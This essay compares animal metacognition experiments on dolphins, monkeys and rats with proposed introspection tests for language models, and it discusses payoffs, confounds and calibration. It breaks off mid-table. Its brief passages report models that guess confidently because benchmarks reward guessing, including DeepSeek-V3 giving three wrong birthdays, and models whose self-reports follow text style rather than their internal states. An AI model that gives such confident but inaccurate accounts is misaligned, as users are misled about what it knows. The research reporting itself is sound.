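# Animal Metacognition Tests as Models for Testing Introspection in AI

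## Why animal tests are proposed for language models

Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive states, such as memory or certainty, and using the result to control behaviour. A student who notices during an exam that she cannot recall a definition is monitoring her memory. When she skips the question and comes back to it later, she is exercising control. Robert Hampton's review *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) opens with a similar example before turning to nonhuman animals.

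Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition in people by asking them how sure they are. Animals cannot answer that question, so since the mid-1990s researchers have built tests in which an animal shows how certain it is by declining a trial, betting on its answer, or looking for information it lacks. Some AI researchers now want to use the same designs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model will produce a fluent answer to any question about its inner states, but the answer is poor evidence about those states.

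Introspection is a system's access to its own current states by a route other than inference from evidence that outsiders also have. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, but anyone else in the room could have done the same. His report would pass the "lightweight" standard that Comşa and Shanahan (2025) propose in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which requires only that a report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the internal state. Song and colleagues also require that process to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, an advantage usually called privileged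 access.

Metacognition can occur without introspection. In one of Hampton's examples, a friend asks a psychologist whether she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. She says yes because of her training, and the friend could have predicted that about as well as she could. Hampton calls this mechanism public. In the other example, a colleague asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She has to try to retrieve it, which nobody can do for her, and Hampton calls this mechanism private. Much of the dispute about animals is over which mechanism produced a given result.

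### How a language model comes to speak of doubt

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. At a low temperature the highest-scoring token is nearly always drawn, while a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the text is a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D show how strongly the model favours its answer. This doesn't mean that anything in the model monitors them. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that these probabilities come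 out of the final layer, so the model has no direct access to them while it is choosing a token, though earlier layers may carry information that correlates with them.

The scores depend on weights that developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to give high probability to a huge body of text, nearly all of it written by people (formally, they minimise the average of −log p over that text). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this objective tends to leave a model calibrated, meaning answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 (2023), which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the reinforcement learning that followed. So the output probabilities can contain good information about likely error before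 anyone asks the model for a report.

Language models learn the vocabulary of doubt through the same objective. People write that they are not sure, that a name is on the tip of their tongue, or that they have a bad feeling about an answer. A model that predicts such text well will produce these sentences where a person would, whether or not it detects anything in itself. Ackerman calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" because they have absorbed many introspective texts and can match one to nearly any context.

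Post-training, the second stage, shapes these sentences further. In *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company writes that, because Claude learned from human text, it expects Claude to reason with human concepts unless something leads it to do otherwise. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, often hedged when users asked about its experiences, with phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic traced instances of this hedging with influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples contributed to an output. According to the company's account, quoted in the essay *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, the search often turned up material about Claude's character, particularly about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. The hedges may still be true, but the training data favoured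 them whatever was going on inside the model.

Training can also discourage models from expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them should always guess. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers was a better sign of ignorance than their wording.

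Song and colleagues had four models from the GPT and Gemini families write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. At settings across the range from 0 to 2, every model nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one. The models also judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did. This test is somewhat harsh, because temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, and a model could infer it only from text already written. Still, the reports sounded like self-knowledge even though they followed the style of the sentence.

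### The common form of the tests

An animal gives no verbal reports to discount, so the case that it introspects has to rest entirely on its behavior. In *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe the choice to continue or abandon a task as an indirect self-report.

The experimenter sets a primary task, which may be a discrimination, a memory test or a question, and varies its difficulty from easy to nearly impossible. The subject may or may not monitor this difficulty. It also has a second response, whose value depends on whether it would get the primary task right. Often this is an opt-out response, which declines the trial in exchange for a small sure reward or an easier trial. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses c points, and opting out earns s points. A subject with probability p of being right can expect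 p − (1 − p)c from answering, so opting out is better whenever p is below (s + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. A subject that opts out mainly on trials below the threshold earns more than one that opts out equally often at random.

If errors carry no penalty and opting out earns nothing, the confidence threshold for answering falls to zero, and declining is never the better choice. Most AI benchmarks are scored this way. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error and stating in the instructions that the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points. This is the same payoff structure as in an animal experiment, except that a monkey has to learn it from rewards and penalties over long training.

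How often a subject opts out proves little, since a cautious animal will decline more than a bold one whatever either of them monitors. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) accordingly calls for measures that separate introspective capacity from such response biases. What the experimenter compares is which trials the subject declines and which it would have failed. Hampton sets out four criteria that a laboratory demonstration of metacognition must meet:

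1. There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. That accuracy or efficiency varies, because otherwise nothing could correlate with it.
3. There is a secondary behaviour, also observable, from which one can infer monitoring or regulation, such as skipping a question.
4. The experimenter explicitly checks whether the two behaviours correlate.

The check is strongest when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, for instance by withholding necessary information on some trials to see whether the subject skips them. According to Hampton, monkeys, rats and a dolphin had met all four criteria by 2009, but pigeons had not done so reliably.

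None of the four criteria refers to an inner state, so they can be applied to machines as well as monkeys, but this also limits what they can establish. For example, memory tests are harder after a long delay, so an animal that had simply learned to decline tests after long delays would meet all four criteria. So would a language model that declined every question about an obscure town.

### From metacognition to introspection

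In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish (2023) set out to define introspection without presupposing a human mind. They call a process introspective if it targets the system's own current mental states, represents those states, and makes the information available for controlling behaviour as the behaviour unfolds. The states must be mental, but the system need not represent them *as* mental. Kammerer and Frankish do not require privileged access either, so they count a creature that interprets itself by the same principles it applies to others. They exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain scans, because that information would usually arrive too late to guide what she is doing.

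In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, the primate researchers Maisy Englund and Michael Beran reply that existing work on primates meets the first and third conditions and leaves the second open. For the first, they cite experiments whose results they think neither reward history nor visible cues can explain. For the third, they describe monkeys that earned a token for each correct answer and lost all their saved tokens after an error. The more tokens a monkey had saved, the wider the range of difficult stimuli on which it cashed them in instead of answering.

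Englund and Beran make a stronger claim about the first condition than others in the field would. They call the evidence against purely associative and public explanations conclusive, whereas Hampton, writing earlier, thought that public mechanisms might explain most or all of the cases known at the time.

The second condition is harder, and Englund and Beran seem to treat it too quickly. They say that nobody can currently know whether animals represent their mental states as such, and that this matters little because Kammerer and Frankish do not require it. But the definition does require the animal to represent its uncertainty in some way, and an animal could act out of uncertainty without representing it at all. In *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) discuss the psychologist Josef Perner's version of this point, that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether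 an animal knows it is in a state or is merely in it. Since animals cannot describe their reasoning, researchers rule out rival explanations one at a time.

### The case for borrowing the methods

*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends that people who test machines rule out alternative explanations, as comparative psychologists do. Comparative psychologists, who study animal behaviour across species, have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities, and have learned to check for both mistakes.

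Tests in comparative psychology have missed abilities the animals had. Dogs did badly at finding a reward when an experimenter hid it in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward there and then showed them the empty container. Early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs had been following the container, and other tasks suggest that they can track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in the trouble language models have had with sums involving large numbers. Some of that trouble came from how the software splits digits into tokens, and results improved greatly when researchers split them differently.

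Observers have also credited animals with abilities they lacked. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to image classifiers that rival people at naming objects but fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, because they rely on superficial textures and patterns.

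A metacognition test could miss an ability that a model has or credit it with one it lacks. A model that never declines a question may have a usable signal of its own uncertainty but have learned in post-training to guess anyway. A model that declines the questions it would get wrong may just be recognising the kinds of question that people find hard.

Using animal tests on language models assumes that introspection means the same thing in humans, animals and AI, even if the implementation differs. The essay *Introspection in LLMs* states this assumption openly. Browning and Veit are more cautious. Inferences about animals rely on shared evolution and on analogy with human minds. Both are weaker grounds for inferences about a machine, which might reach human-level scores on such a test by quite different means. However, researchers can inspect a machine's workings far more closely than an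 animal's.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. A model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable uses its own hidden states, as it does in every task, but nobody calls that introspection. Introspection also requires a second-order computation, one that represents something about the first-order states used in the task. From the outside, such a computation could look the same as a simple rule that triggers a response whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold.

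Suppose a language model declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong, without saying anything about how it felt, and no outsider could have picked them out from the questions alone. What would this show about the model's access to its own states?

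## Declining hard perceptual judgments in dolphins, monkeys and rats

Research on what animals do when they are unsure began with a 1995 study by the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues of Natua, a bottlenose dolphin at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) used the study to explain why a sceptic might not accept its result.

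### Natua and the third response

On each trial Natua heard a repeating tone and swam to one of two paddles. The High response was correct for a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz, and the Low response was correct for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. The easiest Low tone was nearly ten semitones below the High tone, and the hardest ones were almost indistinguishable from it. A correct answer earned Natua a fish, and an error usually led to a timeout, during which he could earn nothing. He could also make a third response, which replaced the trial with an easier one, so he could still get a fish a little later.

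Natua mostly answered High to the 2,100 Hz tone and Low to tones well below it. He also mostly answered High, wrongly, to the Low tones closest to it. For the tones in between, he gave the two answers about equally often, and he used the third response, declining, most often there. His declining peaked at 14 Hz below the High tone, about an eighth of a semitone. He made more errors on the Low tones closest to the High tone, but he declined those less often. This makes sense if he was monitoring doubt, because he would not have doubted his answer to a Low tone that he simply mistook for the High one. People who took the same test also declined sparingly, on tones near their own threshold.

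On easy trials, Natua swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On difficult ones he slowed down and wavered, and he did this on much the same tones for which he used the third response. The psychologist Edward Tolman had described similar "lookings and runnings back and forth" in 1927, and thought that a behaviourist could use them to define consciousness in animals. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming writes in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* that the longer Natua hesitated, the more likely he was to decline. Fleming takes this as a sign that the choice came from real feelings of uncertainty.

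Natua's hesitation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an animal equally drawn to two paddles will waver between them whether or not it monitors its own uncertainty. It could then learn to choose the third option whenever it swims back and forth. Its movements would be a public cue, which an outside observer could also use to judge that the trial was difficult. The experiment can't rule this out because all three responses were available to Natua at the same time.

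### Macaques, capuchins and the cost of guessing

Smith's group calls the third response the "uncertainty response", a name that assumes the response expresses uncertainty. *Opt-out response* is more neutral. Natua got an easier trial when he opted out, but what an animal gets for opting out varies between experiments.

Rhesus macaques usually get nothing for declining a trial. In a common version of the test, a monkey classifies a box of lit pixels on a screen as sparse or dense. According to *Exploring potential mechanisms underlying the lack of uncertainty monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys*, a correct answer earns food, a wrong one brings a timeout, and opting out brings neither and just moves the monkey on to the next trial. Macaques opt out most on the trials where they are most likely to make an error.

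In this version, boxes of a certain density are always the hard ones, so a monkey might learn to avoid those boxes. Wendy Shields, Smith and David Washburn tried to prevent this in 1997 by showing two boxes at a time and having the monkey judge whether their densities were the same or different. The researchers kept adjusting the size of the difference to keep the task hard, and they mixed trials at several overall densities. The same box could therefore appear in both easy and hard trials.

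The two macaques in this study opted out most when the relation between the boxes was hardest to judge. Six people did the same task, and the monkeys' performance profile correlated with theirs at 0.98. Smith and colleagues call the two performances essentially identical. The correlation is impressive, but two sets of curves can rise and fall together without the same process producing them. The correlation also seems to include the Same and Different answers, not just the opt-outs, so part of the agreement may only mean that both species could do the primary task.

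Capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America, behaved very differently. In *The Psychological Organization of “Uncertainty” Responses and “Middle” Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009) had six capuchins classify stimuli as sparse or dense, with the option to decline. In the first experiment, the capuchins almost never declined, although they made many errors.

One explanation is that capuchins lack whatever monitoring macaques have. Another is that they are more willing to gamble. Suppose a monkey dislikes a timeout c times as much as it likes the food it gets for a correct answer. Opting out brings no food, so s is zero and the threshold (s + c)/(1 + c) becomes c/(1 + c). A monkey that guesses between sparse and dense is right half the time, so it gains by opting out only if c is greater than 1. A capuchin that didn't much mind timeouts would do well to answer every time,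 however uncertain it was.

Beran, Perdue and Smith tested this in 2014 by making guesses less likely to succeed. In *What are my chances*, the monkeys had to find the largest of six shapes on a screen, so a pure guess was right only one time in six. A guessing monkey then benefits from opting out once c exceeds 0.2, a much lower threshold. All of the macaques avoided the hardest trials, including some that had never used an opt-out response before. Most of the capuchins now opted out sometimes, though less often than the macaques.

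This suggests that the species differ at least partly in how they treat risk. That doesn't explain everything, because very long timeouts should also raise c, and even then capuchins rarely opted out in the two-choice task. They may discount a delay that comes after an error, or their signal of uncertainty may be weaker. The experiments do not separate these possibilities.

Results from young children are another reason to be cautious about what we infer from an animal that never opts out. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) asked children of about four and a half to give pink presents to one cartoon mouse and blue presents to another. The wrapping came in 20 shades, and the children could pass a present to a helper who knew where it should go. They used the helper most near the middle of the range, but this use was spread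 over roughly the middle third, so it was less precise than opting out usually is in monkeys and human adults. Of the 17 children in the analysis, one asked for help only once and another never did. It would be odd to conclude that these two had no access to their own doubt, since they may have preferred to guess or not have seen the point of the helper.

### Rats judging the length of a noise

Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the Rat*, claimed to show for the first time that rats know when they do not know the answer. Eight rats learned to classify bursts of noise as short or long. The bursts had eight durations from 2 to 8 seconds, each about 22% longer than the last. The four shortest counted as short and the four longest as long. The two durations closest to the boundary, 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, were the hardest to classify.

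*Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes the procedure. After hearing the noise, the rat chose between two lit openings by poking its nose into one of them. One opening led to the test, in which the rat pressed one of two levers to classify the noise as short or long. The correct lever earned six food pellets and the wrong one earned nothing. The other opening skipped the test and earned three pellets for certain. On a third of the trials, only the test opening lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

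*Metacognition in animals*, an earlier review by Crystal and Foote, also gives the reward for declining as three pellets. Foote's doctoral thesis, *Play It Again* (2010), shows three in a diagram of the experiment but gives one in the text. The difference matters because, if declining earned only one pellet, even a rat that was purely guessing would have lost by declining.

Trials on which the rat could not decline the test are *forced trials*. Those on which it could have declined but took the test are *chosen trials*. Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth had argued in 1999 that a metacognitive animal should be more accurate on chosen trials, because it can decline the tests it would probably fail, whereas on forced trials it has to take them. The gap should be widest on hard tests, because the animal would fail few of the easy ones. An animal that declined at random would be equally accurate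 on both kinds of trial.

The design had an advantage over Natua's test because the rats decided before the levers came out, so they could not simply respond to their own wavering between the levers.

Only three of the eight rats showed the pattern. The other five took the test on about 98% of the trials, and Foote and Crystal concluded that these rats had not learned what the openings did and so provided no evidence either way. A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Metacognition in the Rat*, estimates from the published charts that the three rats that showed the pattern declined about 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest tests, compared with 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest. On the hardest durations, they were right about 75% of the time when they chose to take the test and just under 50% when they were forced to.

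The direction of this gap fits metacognition, but it seems too large. On average the three rats declined about 43% of the hardest tests. Suppose that they would have done no better than chance on those, and that they would have got 75% of the rest right, as they did when they chose. Their accuracy on forced trials should then have been:

0.57 × 75% + 0.43 × 50% ≈ 64%

The rats would have had to get about five out of six of the tests they would have declined wrong, far worse than chance, to bring their accuracy on forced tests down to just under 50%. These are rough estimates averaged over three animals, so the result could be partly noise. Alternatively, being forced to take the test may itself have made the rats perform worse, perhaps because the missing option disrupted them. In that case, part of the gap would not be due to the rats identifying the tests they would fail.

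### What the sure reward was worth

The payoffs create another problem. A rat whose chance of being right is p can expect 6p pellets from taking the test. If declining earns s pellets, taking the test is better whenever 6p is greater than s, or when p exceeds s/6. With three pellets for declining, the threshold is exactly one half. Changing the sure reward moves it as follows:

| Pellets for declining | Take the test if the chance of being right exceeds | Average effect of declining for a rat that is guessing |
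|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | loses 2 pellets |
| 2 | 33% | loses 1 pellet |
| 3 | 50% | no difference |
| 4 | 67% | gains 1 pellet |
| 5 | 83% | gains 2 pellets |

A rat choosing between two levers can always have at least a 50% chance of being correct. If it thinks "short" has only a 40% chance, it can press "long" and have a 60% chance. So a rat that used its information well would never earn more by taking the three pellets for declining, and it would earn less whenever it had even a slight idea of the answer. The LessWrong essay makes this criticism, and suggests that the five rats that almost never declined had just worked out how to get the most food.

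That may give them too much credit, since a rat that never learned what the second opening did would behave the same way. But the criticism of the design is sound, because the experiment gave the animals no reason, on average, to use any knowledge they had of their own uncertainty. A rat that disliked risk might still have preferred three guaranteed pellets to an even chance of six, but Foote and Crystal cited evidence that rats tend to take risks in a similar situation.

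The three rats that did decline tests gave up food by doing so. One of them skipped about 40% of the easiest tests, although it got at least 95% of these right when it had to take them. Doubt about the answer does not explain this well, because a test with a 95% chance of success is worth 5.7 pellets on average, about 2.7 more than the rat got for skipping.

Raising the sure reward to four pellets would have made the test fairer. A rat with a 60% chance of being right would then have done better to decline, and one with an 80% chance would have done better to answer, so rats that could tell these cases apart would have earned more than rats that couldn't. Lowering the reward for a correct answer has a similar effect. With five pellets for a correct answer and three for declining, a rat does better to decline when its chance of being right is below 60%.

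### Doubt or a middle category

Even if the payoffs were right and every animal declined most on the hardest stimuli, the result could be explained in two ways. The animal may notice that it is unsure, or it may have learned to give the third response, declining, to stimuli in the middle of the range, just as it learned to give the first response to stimuli at one end and the second to stimuli at the other.

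The experimenters sorted the noises into short and long, but the LessWrong essay proposes that the rats used three categories: they pressed one lever after a short noise, pressed the other after a long noise, and declined the test after a medium one. A rat doing this is judging only the noise, not anything about itself. The proposal also explains why the rats declined some easy tests that they almost never failed. A rat will hardly ever mistake a 2-second noise for a long one, but it may sometimes mistake it for a medium one and decline.

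Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own dolphin, Natua. Tones near his threshold had mostly brought him timeouts, so he may have come to find them slightly unpleasant and learned that the third response got rid of them. He would then have been avoiding an unpleasant sound rather than reporting doubt. They add that an opt-out response that is rewarded directly, as the rats' was with three pellets, may become attractive in its own right.

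Comparing chosen and forced trials does not answer this objection. If a rat is more accurate at the same duration when it chooses to take the test than when it is forced to, it must be deciding when to decline by something that varies from trial to trial. That could simply be how the noise sounds to the rat, which varies even when the duration does not.

A hypothetical rat hears a 3.62-second noise many times. Its estimates of the length vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. On forced trials, it presses "short" whenever the noise seems shorter than 4 seconds, and it is right about 74% of the time. When it can decline, it does so whenever the noise seems to last between 3.6 and 4.4 seconds, which happens on about 42% of trials. It is right on about 83% of the trials it takes. Under the same rule, it would decline a 2-second noise on less than 1% of trials. This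 rat declines hard tests more often and is more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones, even though it only classifies noises as short, medium or long.

The example shows that a first-order process, one that depends only on the strength or content of a state about the world, can produce both signs of metacognition. It does not show that real rats work this way. Crystal and Foote describe metacognition as requiring a secondary representation that operates on the primary one. Here the primary representation would be the impression that the noise lasted 3.9 seconds, and the secondary one would be something like "I can't tell whether this was short or long". But an animal could judge how uncertain it is from how close the impression is to the boundary. The first-order and metacognitive accounts then predict the same choices on every trial.

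Fleming's article includes a case without this ambiguity. Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. Engineers built the rating into Watson, so there is no need to infer it from the pattern of buzzing, but researchers can't look up the corresponding step in a rat.

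Crystal has since changed his mind about his own experiment because of a formal model that Smith and others published in 2008. He writes that in 2007 the field believed only metacognition could produce both an increase in declining and a widening gap between chosen and forced trials, but the model produced both without any monitoring. Foote later tested rats that could hear the noise again before answering. In her thesis she concluded that the data documented metacognition, but the abstract of the 2012 journal article on this method describes a mixed pattern that does not support metacognition in rats.

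The task with two boxes is harder to explain by middle stimuli, because no particular box was the difficult one. Smith and colleagues argue that how sophisticated an opt-out response is depends on the judgment it is attached to. They write that if an animal could report being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, nobody would say that a stimulus had triggered the report. Crystal and Foote argue that a complex task does not require a complex explanation if a simpler process can produce the same data.

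The same-different task rules out a learned aversion to certain densities. But the difference in density between two boxes is also a quantity that the monkey perceives and an experimenter can measure, and it has its own middle range. A monkey might learn to answer Same when it sees no difference, answer Different when it sees a clear one, and opt out when it sees a slight one.

Beran and colleagues compared the two readings directly in capuchins. Six monkeys did one task with an opt-out response and another with the same stimuli, in which a "middle" response to the boxes near the centre of the range earned a reward. The capuchins used the "middle" response but essentially ignored the opt-out. Being able to pick out the middle stimuli was therefore not enough to make them decline, so an opt-out response is not necessarily equivalent to a "middle" response. However, capuchins mostly fail the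 opt-out test, and a macaque that opts out in the middle of the range could be doing so either because it is uncertain or because it has learned to treat those stimuli as a category.

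## Declining and betting on memory tests

In the tone and density tasks, anyone who could hear or see the stimulus could tell whether the trial was hard. In memory tests, what is on the screen reveals less about difficulty. Suppose a monkey sees a picture, waits, and then has to find it among several others. The test is easy if the monkey remembers the picture and hard if it has forgotten, but the screen looks the same in both cases. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, give this as a reason to prefer memory tests to perceptual ones.

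In 1998, Smith, Shields and others showed monkeys a list of pictures one at a time, then a single test picture. The monkeys could report whether it had been on the list or opt out. Monkeys, like people, remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. They opted out more often when the test picture came from a part of the list they remembered badly, although nothing in the picture showed where in the list it had been.

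*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) later tested a more complex kind of memory. Monkeys saw five images in a row, then two of the five, and had to choose the one that had come earlier. They made more errors when the two images had appeared close together in the list, and they avoided those tests more often. The difficulty again depended on something the test screen didn't show, in this case how far apart the images had been in the list.

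In both experiments, however, the opt-out response was on the screen with the test, as it was for Natua, so a monkey could have reacted to its own hesitation between the answers.

### Hampton's two monkeys

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, made two male rhesus macaques decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Each trial began with a sample picture on a touchscreen. The picture then disappeared for a delay, during which the monkey might forget it. On two-thirds of trials, two symbols then appeared. Touching one brought up the test, in which the monkey had to pick out the sample from four pictures, and touching the other cancelled it. On the remaining third of trials, only the first symbol appeared and the monkey had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test earned an ordinary food pellet,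 which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

These rewards gave the monkeys a reason to use whatever they knew about their memory. A monkey that has forgotten the sample has a 25% chance of guessing it from four pictures, so it should decline the test if it prefers a pellet to a 25% chance of a peanut. A monkey that remembers the sample should take the test if it prefers peanuts to pellets. The rewards in Foote and Crystal's experiment had given their rats no such incentive.

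A monkey that declined at random would gain no accuracy by it. Take a hypothetical monkey that remembers 60 samples out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. On forced trials, its accuracy is:

60% + 40% × ¼ = 70%

If the animal declines 40 trials at random, it still gets about 70% of the others right, compared with all of them if it declines exactly the 40 it has forgotten. An animal with an imperfect sense of its own memory would fall in between. For example, if it declines 30 of the forgotten samples and 6 of the remembered ones, it takes 64 tests and gets about 88% of them right.

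Hampton predicted that monkeys able to detect a missing memory would be more accurate when they could decline a test, and would decline most often when he had weakened their memory. One of his two monkeys met these predictions in every condition, and the other did so in all but one. Two animals are weak evidence about a species, but Templer and Hampton later found selective declining in six monkeys, and it carried over to new conditions.

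Hampton weakened the monkeys' memories by lengthening the delay before the test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a later paper about an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests as the delay grew. When they were free to decline, however, their accuracy stayed high even after long delays.

The increase in declining with longer delays isn't strong evidence of private monitoring, because the delay is a public cue that an outside observer could also use. Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests after the same delay is more informative. The length of the delay can't explain a difference between them, and neither can the test screen, which the monkey hasn't seen when it decides. If the monkey is more accurate on the tests it chooses, its choices must depend on something else that varies from trial to trial.

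A monkey that declines a memory test may be responding to something other than its memory. In his 2009 review, Hampton points out that a noise in the room, an itch or a bout of grooming could distract a monkey from the sample. The monkey might then learn to decline after such distractions, without checking what it remembered.

On some trials, Hampton therefore left out the sample picture and ran the rest of the trial as usual. This ensured that the monkey had no memory to use, without relying on a chance distraction. Both monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones. However, a monkey may have declined because it noticed the missing picture and the trial seemed odd. On its first such trial, it could not yet have learned from earlier tests that these trials go badly.

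If the monkeys did check their memory, Hampton describes three ways they could have done it. In the simplest, the monkey detects only that a memory is present and learns nothing about its content. In another, it recalls the image and judges how vivid it is. In the most demanding, it tries to remember the occasion on which it saw the sample and declines the test if it can't. All three would produce the same choices in this experiment, so we can't tell from the result how rich the monkey's access to its memory is.

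Hampton also points out that private monitoring and associative learning are compatible. A monkey has to learn what the two symbols do, and it may learn to touch one of them when a memory is missing just as it would learn to touch it when a light comes on. The ordinary rules of learning would apply in both cases, but the first signal would be unusual because it is a state of the monkey's own mind.

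### Why the order of events matters

When an animal sees the test and the opt-out response together, the possible responses compete because it can make only one. If it remembers the sample well, it is strongly drawn to the right picture and touches it at once. If it has forgotten, none of the pictures draws it much, and it may opt out simply because no other response is stronger. The animal would then decline the tests it was likely to fail, without judging its memory. Hampton calls this *response competition* and compares it to a rat that knows where the food is in a maze and runs straight there, which leaves it little chance to explore.

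Deciding before the test removes this competition, because no test pictures are present to attract the monkey. As with Foote and Crystal's rats, it also removes any wavering or slowness that the test might cause. As Hampton (2019) argues, memory itself is one of the few things left for a monkey to monitor during the delay. Psychologists call a judgment made before the test *prospective* and one made while the test is in view *concurrent*.

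But the test pictures can also provide genuine information about memory. People often recognise a face they couldn't have recalled a moment earlier, and if asked beforehand whether they remembered it, they would have had to say no. A monkey that decides before seeing the test pictures lacks this sense of familiarity, so a poor prospective judgment may mean only that the relevant signal was not yet available.

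*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared the judgments six male rhesus monkeys made about their memory before a test appeared and while it was in view. One task favoured working memory, which an animal must keep active during the delay, and the other favoured familiarity, which the test picture triggers. The monkeys judged their memory accurately at both times in both tasks, and they were most accurate in the familiarity task when the test was in view.

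This is roughly what one would expect if monkeys use whatever memory signals they have at the time. Response competition could also have contributed to the advantage of concurrent judgments, but it can't explain why prospective judgments were accurate as well.

### Bets after the answer

An animal can also express confidence after it has answered. In Kornell, Son and Terrace's *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), rhesus macaques saw a series of six pictures and then nine pictures at once, only one of which had been in the series. The monkey touched the picture it thought it had seen and then, before finding out whether it was right, chose between two betting symbols. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was correct and lost three if it was wrong. A low bet won one token either way. The monkey could exchange its tokens for food.

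A monkey with probability p of being right can expect 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, tokens from a high bet. A low bet earns one token, so a high bet earns more on average when p is above two-thirds. A monkey that has guessed among nine pictures is right one time in nine, so it would lose about 2.3 tokens on average by betting high. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

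The monkeys had first learned to bet on perceptual tasks. Kornell and colleagues report that the monkeys transferred this skill immediately to a new perceptual task and to the memory task. A rule learned in training, such as betting low when two shapes looked nearly the same size, would not help a monkey decide whether it had correctly remembered a photograph. The transfer therefore counts against the idea that the monkeys had only learned which stimuli went with which bet.

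The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys' Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants* described the study as the first demonstration that monkeys could acquire metacognitive skills. This gives the study too much credit, since Hampton's monkeys had declined memory tests six years earlier. The transfer between tasks was the more original result. Monkeys in the study also learned to ask for hints.

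Betting after an answer rules out response competition too, because the monkey has already finished the test. Subias and colleagues say another advantage of judgments made before or after a test is that they are free from behavioural cues. This is right for judgments made before the test but less convincing for bets made afterwards, because the monkey could have noticed how long it took to answer, and animals often respond more slowly when they are wrong.

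A monkey might therefore bet low whenever it has just answered slowly. Since slow answers tend to be worse in both perceptual and memory tasks, this rule would transfer from one to the other. Response time would also be a public cue, because an observer timing the monkey could use it too. Hampton's design avoids this problem because the monkey chooses whether to take the test before the test begins.

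Monkeys can also bet confidently when they are wrong. Michael Beran's 2019 survey *Animal Metacognition* describes a 2017 study in which Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon found that monkeys' confidence followed how salient the stimuli were rather than how well the monkeys did, in both perceptual and memory tests. People make similar mistakes, and Beran treats the errors as a sign that monkeys evaluate themselves in a humanlike way. The errors also show that a monkey's confidence can come at least partly from the picture in front of it, which any observer can see.

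### Separating good bets from bold ones

Psychologists call the primary task the *type-1* task, and telling one's own right answers from one's wrong ones the *type-2* task. *Type-2 sensitivity* is how well a subject does the second, for instance how well its bets separate right answers from wrong ones. A hypothetical monkey answers 100 questions under Kornell's rules, gets 60 right, and bets as follows:

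| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High bet | 45 | 10 |
| Low bet | 15 | 30 |

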